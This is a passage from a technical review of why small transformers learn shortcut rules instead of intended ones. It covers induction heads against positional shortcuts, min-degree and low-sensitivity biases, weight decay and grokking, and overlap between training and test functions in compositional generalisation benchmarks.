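Each trigger has its own content link, so the strongest positional link is roughly N_trg × R times as strong as any one of them. The induction head should therefore outweigh the positional shortcut when R is small compared with 1/N_trg. Kawata and colleagues proved a version of this for unlimited training data, with two thresholds that are both of order 1/N_trg. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained network predicts correctly for every pair of gaps that fits within its maximum length. If R is above the upper one, the network fails on at least one test sequence. In the sequence they construct to prove this, the random tokens are all the same letter u, and the network outputs u.

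More triggers make the task harder because each content link gets a smaller share of the training. Every sequence with a gap of 3 strengthens the same positional link, whichever trigger it contains, but it strengthens only that trigger's content link. With ten triggers instead of two, R has to be about five times lower. R is always at least one divided by the number of different gaps, so the number of gaps must grow at least in proportion to the number of triggers.

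The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the thresholds, so we cannot use it to determine whether 0.27 is low enough for two triggers. Its proof uses loose inequalities, and the one that establishes failure does so only when there are more than 35 triggers. A second theorem, for limited data, shows that greater variety requires more data, with the number of training sequences needed growing at least in proportion to the number of equally common gaps.

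### Accuracy and errors in trained networks

To test the theory, Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer networks on 8,192 sequences each. They tried every range of gaps with a minimum and maximum between 3 and 15, and tested each network on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. Accuracy on these sequences tended to rise as the maximum gap increased with the minimum held fixed. With more triggers, the networks needed a larger maximum gap to generalise.

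They also checked which wrong tokens a network produced, to find out which rule it had learned. A network using the positional shortcut should produce the token in the middle of the sequence, such as the b in the test row above. They call this the pseudo-trigger error.

The theory also predicts a "leftmost" error. The gradient step creates mixed links, including one from the trigger's identity to a fixed position. This link raises the score of position ℓ + 2 whenever the last token is that trigger, regardless of sequence length. If all gaps are equally common, the link is strongest for the shortest gap, so the network may copy from the earliest position where an answer appeared in training. Like the content links, these mixed links weaken as the number of triggers grows, so this error is most likely when there are few.

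The one-layer networks made both kinds of error. Pseudo-trigger errors were most frequent when the range of gaps was narrow, and both kinds declined as the maximum gap increased. The counts are slightly too high because the token at the wrong position is sometimes the correct answer by chance. Even so, the errors are better evidence of a positional rule than low accuracy would be, since a network with no definite rule should not favour these two positions.

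All the test sequences had lengths that also occurred in training, and only the first trigger was in an unusual position. According to the equations, this is the hardest case for the induction head, because the network has learned a positional link for the sequence's final position. If a sequence ends where no training sequence ended, the network has no such link, and only the weaker mixed links compete with the content link. A test on longer inputs could therefore miss this shortcut.

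Kawata and colleagues also tested a more ordinary network with three layers, feedforward networks and separate key and query matrices. They trained all its weights together with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The training set had 32,768 sequences, with minimum gaps from 4 to 20 and maximum gaps of up to 40. Greater variety again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both errors, though the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer network. This may be partly because the training steps were much smaller and so did not force attention onto a single position straight away.

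This experiment used only one trigger, so it is a limited test of the induction head. A network can solve the task by always looking for the token after that trigger, without comparing the last token with earlier ones. Good accuracy on unequal gaps shows that the network uses content, but not that it can match arbitrary tokens. Training stopped once accuracy on new sequences from the training distribution passed 90%, so we don't know whether longer training would have changed the rule the network learned.

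### Longer gaps help but cost more

The max-sum ratio, R, depends on the length of the gaps as well as their number. With six equally common gaps, R is 0.27 if they range from 3 to 8 but 0.20 if they range from 10 to 15. The shortest gaps have the strongest positional links, and the links become more equal in strength when the whole range shifts to longer gaps.

The effect of length is much greater when R has to be very low. With equally common gaps, reducing R to 0.1 requires every gap from 1 to 12,367 if the shortest gap is 1, but only those from 10 to 26 if the shortest is 10. In general, the required range grows exponentially with the number of triggers if the shortest gap is 1, but only in proportion to it if the shortest gap is about as large as that number.

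Longer sequences are more expensive, however, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. A better option is to make long gaps more common than short ones within the same range. The table compares four training distributions, using the average squared gap as a rough measure of cost:

| Gaps in training | Max-sum ratio | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 | 9 |
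| 3 to 8, equally common | 0.27 | 33 |
| 3 to 8, each in proportion to its length | 0.17 | 39 |
| 10 to 15, equally common | 0.20 | 159 |

Making gap 8 more common than gap 3 offsets the weaker effect of long sequences, so all six gaps count equally in R. This gives a lower ratio than moving the whole range to 10–15 and uses about a quarter of the compute.

Kawata and colleagues proved that this shape brings R down to 1/N_trg with the least average compute per sequence. The best distribution uses gaps from 1 to N_trg, each with a probability proportional to its length. With four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training sequences. The calculation sets the unknown constant in the threshold to one and leaves out the number of sequences needed. It also includes gaps shorter than 4, which the main theorem excludes. The advice to favour longer gaps is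 therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### How far the result reaches

In this analysis, the induction head is itself a lookup table, with one content link per trigger. Training creates no link for a token that has never served as a trigger. The tests used only triggers from training, so "out-of-distribution" here means familiar triggers in new positions. As with the totals in parity, success depends on whether training includes enough examples for each table entry the network uses.

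The theory covers only one gradient step for each matrix. Ordinary training takes many steps, and an early advantage for one rule may not last. The theory also assumes absolute positions, where each position has its own number. Many language models instead use relative positions, which encode the distance between tokens. Such a model could still learn to copy from four places back when the gap is always 3, but with mixed gaps the distance varies, so it would need some other way to find the middle of the sequence. Kawata and colleagues leave open the question of shortcuts under relative positions.

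The researchers added the record of the previous token to the input by hand because, according to *What One Cannot, Two Can*, a single layer without it would have to be exponentially large to do the induction head's job. With the record, one layer can carry out either rule, and the training data determines which one it learns. Too few layers therefore cannot explain why these networks learned the shortcut. The record also makes it easier for the induction head to compete with the positional rule. An ordinary transformer has to learn to fetch the previous token in an earlier layer, whereas a positional rule needs only one layer. The three-layer network showed the same trend without the added record, but that experiment did not track how the layers came to work together.

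### When the induction head has to form by itself

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this process in two-layer transformers in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A chain with ten symbols is defined by a 10 × 10 table of probabilities. The researchers generated K such tables at random and used only these chains for training, so a larger K means more varied training data.

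Gibson and colleagues reproduced a pattern of learning on this task that Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had described in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. At first, the network predicts each symbol according to how often it has appeared in the sequence so far. Later it learns one of two better methods. The first is a statistical form of the induction head, which finds all earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages over what followed them, and it works for any chain. The second is to recognise which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use the stored table for that chain. This method gives good predictions after fewer symbols but fails on chains that were not in the training set.

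With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went straight to memorising them. With more, they first formed an induction head.

Gibson and colleagues traced how the networks carry out each method. In both, the first attention layer fetches the previous symbol, so that each position holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. In the induction head, the second attention layer searches these pairs for matches with the current symbol. In the memorising network, the second layer averages over all pairs, and a feedforward network uses the average to produce the right chain's probabilities. They checked this with activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another input. When they replaced the average for a sequence from chain A with one from chain B, the network predicted according to B's table.

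A careful calculation finds two weak regularities in the data that help gradient descent start learning the induction head, although neither of its parts, the fetching or the matching, seems useful without the other. A rougher calculation suggests that gradient descent would not start on either part. One regularity is that, averaged over random chains, the next symbol is slightly more likely to be the one that came just before the current symbol, so attending to the previous position helps prediction slightly. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity from the data of a simplified model, attention to the previous symbol grew much more slowly at first, as the theory predicted. Once both parts have some strength, they reinforce each other and the loss drops abruptly.

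This takes the same time however many chains there are, whereas memorising takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold of 94 as the point where the two processes are about equally fast. The network gives more weight to whichever circuit currently predicts better, and that circuit then receives more of the gradient, so a small early lead tends to grow.

They tested this explanation by changing training in two ways. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous symbol roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which makes memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different random starts, each network either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

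Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had also studied such competing circuits, as an alternative to the view that networks generalise because they run out of room to memorise. Gibson and colleagues found a role for both explanations. Learning speed determines which method comes first, but capacity matters later. With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, a network first generalises, but with enough further training it memorises the chains and loses its ability to handle new ones. Above 7,000, it apparently cannot store enough of them for memorising to be an advantage. The researchers estimated the upper threshold by extrapolating how the time until memorisation grows with K, so it is less certain than the lower one.

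Variety works in a similar way in both studies. It spreads the training for a specific rule over many gaps or chains, while every sequence helps the general rule. The studies differ later in training because the two rules in the trigger task have the same training score, whereas memorising the chains gives a lower training loss than the induction head. Greater variety can therefore delay memorisation without preventing it, and a theory based on the first gradient step would miss the later switch from the induction head to memorisation.

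The memorising method is also not quite a shortcut as defined earlier, because the correct answers differ between training and testing. The best prediction for a sequence of symbols depends on which chains could have produced it. If a network is only given sequences from the training chains, memorising those chains is the better solution.

These results also count against a simple link between few layers and poor generalisation. The memorising method needs both attention layers and both feedforward networks, while an induction head can work with the attention layers alone. The method that fails on new chains therefore uses at least as many consecutive stages as the one that handles them. In a stripped-down model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the feedforward network that produces the predictions left less room for memorisation, which stopped being worthwhile at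 a tenth as many chains.

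## Why training settles on the shortcut

A network with enough layers for the intended rule can still learn a shortcut, so a lack of layers cannot be the whole explanation. The usual argument adds a claim about training. It has four premises:

1. Several rules fit the training data.
2. The shortcut is easier than the intended rule for a shallow model to express or learn.
3. Gradient descent favours the easier rule.
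4. The test includes inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree.

If all four premises hold, the model fails the test. But if we can only tell which rule is easier by checking which one the network learned, the third premise is true by definition and the argument doesn't explain the failure.

### Rules with the same training score

Suppose each input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product x₁·x₂. In training, x₁ is always +1.

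| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Correct answer, x₁·x₂ | Rule "output x₂" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −1 |

The rule "output x₂" fits the training data perfectly and is wrong on every input with x₁ = −1.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies problems of this kind, where training leaves out part of the input space. Because x₁ is 1 in every training input, x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)·Δ(x) fits the data for any function Δ. If the inputs have 15 bits, 16,384 of them never appear, and a rule can give any answer to each without increasing the training error. Abbe and colleagues accept that no algorithm can be expected to get such inputs right from the data alone. It remains to explain why different networks tend to get them wrong in the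 same way.

Exact ties between rules are rare outside constructed examples, so the first premise is open to objection. If just 1% of the training inputs had x₁ = −1, the rule "output x₂" would have a mean squared error of 0.04 instead of zero, and gradient descent could reduce it. In the parity task, unusual totals were rare in training, but most did occur. The premise therefore has to be weakened to the claim that several rules fit almost equally well. The outcome then depends on how long training lasts and how much the rare examples count.

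### A preference for low degree

Abbe and colleagues measure a rule's difficulty by its degree. We can write any function of ±1 bits in exactly one way as a sum of products of distinct bits, each with a coefficient. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The degree is the number of bits in the longest product, so the majority vote has degree 3, x₁x₂ has degree 2 and x₂ has degree 1.

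Among all the rules that fit the training data, the min-degree rule puts as little weight as possible on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. In the two-bit example, the min-degree rule is "output x₂". For a model trained to compute the majority vote of three voters, on data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1, the rule is (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. This matches the majority on all six voting patterns in the training data, but when voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it outputs +1 even though the majority voted −1.

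Abbe and colleagues proved that training leads to the min-degree rule in three simplified types of network. One is the random features model, which computes many fixed, random functions of the input and learns only how to weight them. Products of many bits make up very little of a typical random function. With d input bits, a solution of degree k therefore needs output weights whose squared size is at least of order dᵏ, so the squared size is about d times as large for x₁x₂ as for x₂. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it learns x₂. The proof applies to rules that depend on a fixed number of bits, in the limit of many input bits and many random functions. The result also depends on the type of random function. If each one squares a weighted sum of the bits, single bits have no advantage over pairs.

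The other two proofs are for linear networks with either a separate chain of weights for each input bit or two fully connected layers. These networks cannot compute x₁x₂, so the proofs use a simpler target, x₁ + x₂. If x₁ is always +1 during training and the initial weights are small, the network learns approximately 1 + x₂. The constant in the last layer can grow at full speed from the start, while the contribution of x₁ grows slowly at first because it passes through weights that are still tiny.

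For transformers, Abbe and colleagues have only experimental evidence. They trained encoder transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, on three functions of 15 bits, using every input outside the excluded region. The learned rules, averaged over ten runs, were very close to the min-degree ones. For the product of two bits that were never both −1 in training, the networks learned approximately x₁ + x₂ − 1. This is correct on the three combinations in the training data but gives −3 instead of +1 on the fourth.

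The preference was weaker in transformers where each position attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models. With 16 bits, no position encodings and x₁ always +1, such networks learned on average 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂. When x₁ = −1, this equals −0.10x₂, which only just has the correct sign. Adding position encodings reduced the coefficient of x₁x₂ from 0.55 to 0.17. When x₂ was the constant bit instead, the networks almost entirely ignored it. Encoder transformers also came close to learning the true product of four bits, one of them constant, when the input contained no irrelevant bits. Adding a few irrelevant bits was enough to prevent this. The preference for low degree is therefore common in these small transformers, but it depends on details largely unrelated to the number of layers.

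### Sensitivity to single bits

A second measure of difficulty is sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For strings of n bits, average sensitivity is n for parity, about √n for a majority vote and 1 for "report the first bit". In the two-bit example, it is 2 for x₁x₂ and 1 for x₂.

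Degree and sensitivity are related. To get the average sensitivity from the sum of products, we square each coefficient, multiply by the number of bits in its product and add the results. For the majority of three, this gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. A direct count gives the same average, since two of the eight voting patterns have sensitivity 0 and the other six have sensitivity 2. But a rule can be easier by one measure and harder by the other. The min-degree substitute for the majority vote has a lower degree than the real one but is more sensitive, with an average of 2.5 by the same formula.

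Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why high sensitivity is a problem. If attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by an amount of order 1/n, yet for parity this change must reverse the answer. The network can magnify the change with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread and so enlarges the differences between nearly equal entries. Parity requires a combination of weight size and magnification from layer normalisation that grows with the length of the input.

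Strong magnification makes a network fragile because it depends on entries almost cancelling, which small changes in the weights disturb. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by moving all the weights a tiny distance in a random direction and taking the average squared change in output. For functions with two possible outputs, they prove that on long inputs this quantity is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, if the network is wide enough relative to its depth. The bound is close to 1 for parity and goes to zero for majority and "report the first bit" as n grows. The region of low loss around a network that computes parity is therefore very narrow, and gradient descent can easily miss it. Even weights just outside that region would produce errors on long enough inputs.

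They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. As the strings got longer, the valley around the solution became steadily narrower for parity but hardly changed for the other functions. They also trained networks on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions, and then had the networks label all of the strings. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new networks that fitted them on all the strings ended up in wider valleys. This is direct evidence that the preference for less sensitive functions affects answers on inputs outside the training set. The proof covers the shape of the loss for encoder transformers on very long inputs and does not follow training step by step.

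Such limits need careful interpretation. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) later proved that, for almost every choice of weights, many sufficiently long input strings have the property that flipping any single bit leaves the transformer's output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so a transformer with randomly chosen weights will almost never compute parity correctly at every length. The function that returns the first bit has no such strings either, yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem does not give the length at which the difficulty begins.

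Parity is also hard for networks other than transformers. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a noisy version of gradient descent fails to learn any fixed parity above a minimal size in networks with one hidden layer. Training may also face obstacles other than a narrow valley. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different type of model, in which a downhill path from a half-learned parity always exists but may be very hard to follow.

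The preference for insensitive rules can lead a network to the wrong rule even when the training data cover the whole input space. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) considers training inputs in which noise has flipped some of the bits. The rule that best predicts the answer from the noisy bits is usually less sensitive than the true rule, and transformers generally fail to learn the true rule. But the preference helps whenever the intended rule is insensitive. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data follow such rules.

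### How much of the difficulty comes from depth

The evidence for the second premise, which is about shallow models, is mixed. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows little faster than √n, so no such network can compute parity at every length. Their networks have a fixed width, whereas the one-layer method of counting the 1s needs a feedforward network that grows with the input. Two fixed-width layers are enough to compute parity, or four under more realistic assumptions. For parity, adding a second layer therefore makes the intended rule possible but does not make it easy to learn.

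Depth hardly matters in the two-bit example. Transformers learn products of a few bits well when all the bits vary in training, so the networks of Abbe and colleagues could have learned x₁x₂. Hahn and Rofin's result applies at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough. They speculate that the difficulty is a general limit of parallel computation with bounded depth, which would connect it to shallowness.

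### Initial weights and weight decay

The strongest evidence against a simple version of the third premise comes from experiments that change only the training settings, not the data or architecture. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used four operations: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each input contains a number and two operations to apply in order, so 23 with "add 5, add 1" gives 29. Training included 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and left out "subtract 2, subtract 8" and its reverse. No other pair adds up to −10, so a network cannot get the missing pairs right by treating them like a familiar one.

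The researchers varied the size of the random initial weights and the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. With large initial weights, the networks memorised the training examples and did poorly even on new examples of familiar pairs. With medium initial weights, they did well on familiar pairs but failed on the missing pairs. With small initial weights and strong weight decay, they did well on both. For a layer with 64 inputs, typical initial weights in the three cases would be about 0.44, 0.13 and 0.04.

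Zhang and colleagues also examined smaller, two-layer networks by blocking information about the second operation. Inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 + 5 and 27 + 1, then produced similar vectors in a successful network but not in one that had learned each pair separately. The successful networks' weights also pointed in fewer distinct directions, which made the networks effectively simpler. On COGS, a test of unseen combinations in English-like sentences, the good and bad settings both scored over 99% in distribution after 20,000 training examples, but their out-of-distribution scores still differed considerably.

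The timing of weight decay matters too. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained two-layer transformers on a similar task with eight operations, each a random rearrangement of 16 symbols. On unseen pairs, accuracy was 15% without weight decay and 91% with constant weight decay. Ali then applied the same total amount within a quarter of the training run:

| When weight decay was on | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
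|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |

Ali explains this with a simplified model that has one path for memorising each pair and another for combining the two operations. The combining path depends on the product of two weight matrices, so halving the initial weights makes it learn about four times more slowly, while memorising is unaffected. The model therefore memorises first. Weight decay then weakens the memorised answers, which leaves an error for the combining path to correct. On this account, very early weight decay has no effect because the model has not memorised anything yet.

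That cannot be the full explanation. Delaying the 5,000-step window of weight decay by 400 steps raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. If weight decay in the first 400 steps had no effect, the whole improvement would have to come from the 400 steps added at the end. It seems at least as likely that strong weight decay at the start does harm. Each accuracy is an average over only three or four runs.

The two studies also disagree about how small the initial weights should be. In Ali's experiments, all 12 runs reached at least 84% with typical weights of 0.14 in a layer with 64 inputs, but only 8 of 12 exceeded 50% with weights of about 0.06. Limited training time may explain the difference, since smaller weights slow the combining path. The two studies also used different tasks.

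### Grokking

Weight decay has a similar role in grokking, when a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022 using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so that 96 + 2 = 1 if the modulus is 97. Ali describes weight decay as a critical ingredient. Once a network has memorised the training sums, the loss is close to zero and barely changes the weights, but weight decay continues to shrink them. If a general rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights, it can gradually replace the memorised answers. The timing of weight decay seems to matter less here than on Ali's task. A well-chosen constant weight decay led to grokking five times faster than weight decay applied during only one period.

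Grokking shows that "easier" has at least two meanings: the memorised table is quicker to learn, while the general rule needs smaller weights. Gradient descent can favour the table early in training and the rule later, so the third premise means little without a stated stopping point for training.

More weight decay and longer training are not general cures for shortcuts. In modular arithmetic and on the tasks of Zhang and Ali, the alternative to the intended rule is a large table, so a pressure towards simplicity works against the table. In the two-bit example, however, the shortcut is the simpler rule. In the random features model the shortcut also needs smaller weights, so the same pressure would favour it even more.

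How simple a rule is for a network also depends on the network's components, so changing them can make a rule easier to learn without adding layers. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed curves in transformers' feedforward and attention calculations with curves fitted to each task, then retrained the networks from scratch. On some tasks, standard transformers fitted the training data but did not reach perfect test accuracy, while transformers with the new curves did. The new curves also improved copying of sequences longer than those in training, although the researchers had used some longer sequences to choose the curves. Most benefits did not carry over to other tasks, where many of the modified networks did worse than a standard transformer.

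### How much training runs differ

Networks trained with the same settings can learn different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. They varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads, the weight decay, the random initial weights and the order of the data.

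In training, every valid string was properly nested, like (()), and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or just comparing the two totals. The test strings had equal totals but incorrect nesting, like )((). All the networks scored at least 99% on new strings similar to the training ones. On the test strings, accuracy ranged from near 0% for networks that compared totals to high for those that checked nesting.

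| Layers | Rules that the networks followed on the test strings | Rule that became more common with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal totals, or a rule based on the first bracket | Equal totals |
| 2 | Equal totals or nesting | Nesting |
| 3 | Equal totals or nesting | Equal totals |

The one-layer results best support the second premise here. The plain method of checking the nesting passes information between positions twice, first to count the unclosed brackets at each position and then to find out whether this count ever falls below zero. No one-layer network learned to do this. Greater depth did not always help, however, as two-layer networks checked the nesting more often than three-layer ones. Within a single setting, the outcome could depend on the initial weights and the order of the data. So gradient descent does not simply settle on the easier of two rules, unless the difficulty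 of a rule also depends on the random start.

Li and colleagues then tested whether attention patterns on ordinary strings could predict which rule a network would follow on the test strings. They looked for heads whose attention from the final token separated positions where the count was below zero from the rest. Both two-layer and three-layer networks were more likely to check the nesting if they had such a head. The attention patterns improved the prediction even when the training settings were known.

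The heads could predict which rule a network followed without carrying out that rule. Replacing all attention with equal weights lowered test accuracy in networks with heads that consistently favoured positions below zero, but raised it in networks whose heads switched preference according to the count at the end of the string. Because the replacement affected every head at once, it cannot isolate the effect of any one head. It lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5 percentage points on average, so these patterns would have seemed to matter little in an experiment restricted to the training distribution.

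### When the rule meets the test

The fourth premise is usually true by design, since researchers choose test inputs on which the rules disagree. But how much damage a shortcut does depends on how often such inputs occur, so the same preference for low degree leads to very different error rates. "Output x₂" is wrong on half of all possible inputs, whereas the min-degree substitute for the majority vote picks the wrong winner in one of the eight voting patterns.

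The argument also assumes that a network applies the same rule in the test as in training, which is not always true. Some of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, accepted test strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They cannot have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Many other one-layer networks passed through a similar stage early in training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survives as a leftover circuit, which the network learns to suppress on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, these networks failed the test because of a rule that did not fit the training data.

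## What counts as an unseen combination

A shortcut lowers a network's test score only if the test includes inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Tests of unseen combinations can lack such inputs without anyone noticing, because a sequence of operations that never appeared in training may have exactly the same effect as one that did. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that such duplicates may explain many of the reported successes of direct models, which learn to output only the final answer.

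### New sequences and new functions

Consider three operations on strings. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most frequent letter. There are six orders in which to apply them, but only two overall functions:

| Orders | banana | pepper | Overall function |
|---|---|---|---|
| filter → mode → sort, filter → sort → mode, sort → filter → mode | a | e | Return the most frequent vowel |
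| mode → filter → sort, mode → sort → filter, sort → mode → filter | a | nothing | Return the most frequent letter if it is a vowel |

Suppose training includes every order of the three operations except sort → filter → mode. This sequence is new, but it computes the same function as two of the training sequences, which also return the most frequent vowel. A network can therefore pass the test by checking that filter comes before mode and ignoring sort, without carrying out the three operations in turn.

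Most benchmarks use the first definition, under which a combination is unseen if the sequence does not occur in training. Pruthi and colleagues argue for the second, under which it is unseen only if its overall function is also new. They call two sequences F and F′ equivalent over a set of inputs if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in the set. The overlap between training and test is then

δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (all test sequences)

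Comparing only the training and test inputs would not reveal this overlap. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points out that DBCA, an established method for assessing such splits, examines only the inputs or only the outputs, not the mapping between them. Some experimenters do account for the mapping, as Zhang and colleagues did when choosing which pairs of additions and subtractions to leave out of training.

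### Direct models with and without equivalents

Pruthi and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with three layers and six attention heads per layer. Each input listed the operations in order, followed by one or two strings of six letters. Direct models had to output only the final string, while step-by-step models also had to write every intermediate string.

The researchers used two sets of six operations. The "uniform" set consists of random bijections, each of which replaces letters according to a fixed one-to-one table. Two different sequences of these operations almost never have the same effect, and the researchers found no duplicates when they compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings. The "diverse" set consists of sort, filter, mode, shift (which moves each letter one place on in the alphabet), concatenate (which joins two strings) and union (which joins them and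 drops repeated letters). Equivalent sequences are common in this set. For example, concatenate and union give the same result when the joined string has no repeated letters.

No sequence used an operation twice, so there were 30 possible sequences of two operations and 720 of six. The researchers trained the models on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. In some runs, they padded the sequences to seven places with the identity, an operation that changes nothing.

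| Operations | Identity padding | Direct models on new sequences | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bijections | no | 0% at every length from two to six | near-perfect |
| Random bijections | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| String functions | no | substantial, especially for four to six operations | near-perfect |
| String functions | yes | near-perfect | near-perfect |

The direct models that scored 0% were right on all the training examples and on at least 90% of new strings for the sequences they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this failure.

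Padding makes the test much easier because the identity can appear anywhere in the sequence. A sequence of six bijections and one identity has seven versions with the same effect, so in a random 80/20 split, a test sequence has on average 4.8 equivalents in training. That is about as many as a direct model needs. In a separate experiment, these models could handle unseen versions of a function only if training included at least four or five others. A model can then pass the test by storing one letter table for each order of the six bijections and ignoring the identity.

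### How much the functions have to differ

For the string functions, the researchers first had to find out which sequences were equivalent. They took the 720 sequences of six operations and calculated for each pair how often the outputs matched on 1,000 random inputs. If the share was above 1%, they linked the two sequences, and they treated each group of linked sequences as a class. This gave 14 classes. They then varied how many test sequences had members of their class in training:

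| Test sequences with equivalents in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rises steeply but far from proportionally. At 50%, it is only about a quarter of what it would be if every test sequence with an equivalent were as easy as those in the last row. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models need equivalents in training, but that having them is not enough. Some classes have only four to six members, and some equivalences hold for only some of the inputs.

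A 1% match is a very weak form of equivalence, so they repeated the experiment with higher thresholds:

| Match needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy, no test sequence shares a class with training | Accuracy, all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The middle column rises because a strict threshold misses near-duplicates. If two sequences give the same output on 90% of inputs, they count as different under a 95% threshold, so one can be in training and the other in the test. A network that gives the training sequence's answer will then be right on 90% of test inputs. The test function is technically new because it differs from the training function on some inputs, but a high score on it proves little unless we know how well the closest training function does on the same inputs.

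The 1% threshold has a different weakness. If sequence A matches B on a few inputs and B matches C on a few others, all three end up in one class, even if A and C never agree. Sequences in the same class also tend to end with the same operations. One class of 38, for example, consists mostly of sequences that end with union or concatenate followed by shift. Keeping a whole class out of training therefore also removes most examples of that ending, which may explain part of the drop to zero. The 0% for random bijections is better evidence, because those splits were random.

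### Unfamiliar positions and pairs

Step-by-step models did not need equivalents, but they did need to see the operations in the right places. Module coverage describes how well training shows each operation in the positions and pairings in which it is tested. Pruthi and colleagues measure the gap between training and test in two ways:

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ))

D_pair = KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′))

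Tⱼ is the operation at position j in a sequence of k operations, and (T, T′) is any pair of neighbouring operations. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows when what is common in the test is rare in training. Suppose that 90% of training sequences begin with sort and 10% with filter, and that the test reverses these shares. The divergence at the first position is then 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76. If the test uses an operation at a position where it never occurs in training, the divergence is infinite.

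To widen the gap gradually, the researchers made half the operations common at each position in training and rare there in the test, and did the reverse for the other half. At the strongest setting, the sampling weights differed by a factor of 220. Direct and step-by-step models both got steadily worse as D_pos grew. Strong skew also reduces the number of different training sequences, from 360 to 50 in one case, so the researchers compared these models with others trained on equally few sequences without skew. Skew still made the models worse, though less on the string functions than the first results suggested. Unfamiliar pairs of neighbours mattered less for bijections, unless training left out a pair entirely.

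Step-by-step models with absolute position encodings were more sensitive to unfamiliar positions than those with relative encodings, particularly on bijections. This resembles the positional shortcut in Kawata and colleagues' trigger task.

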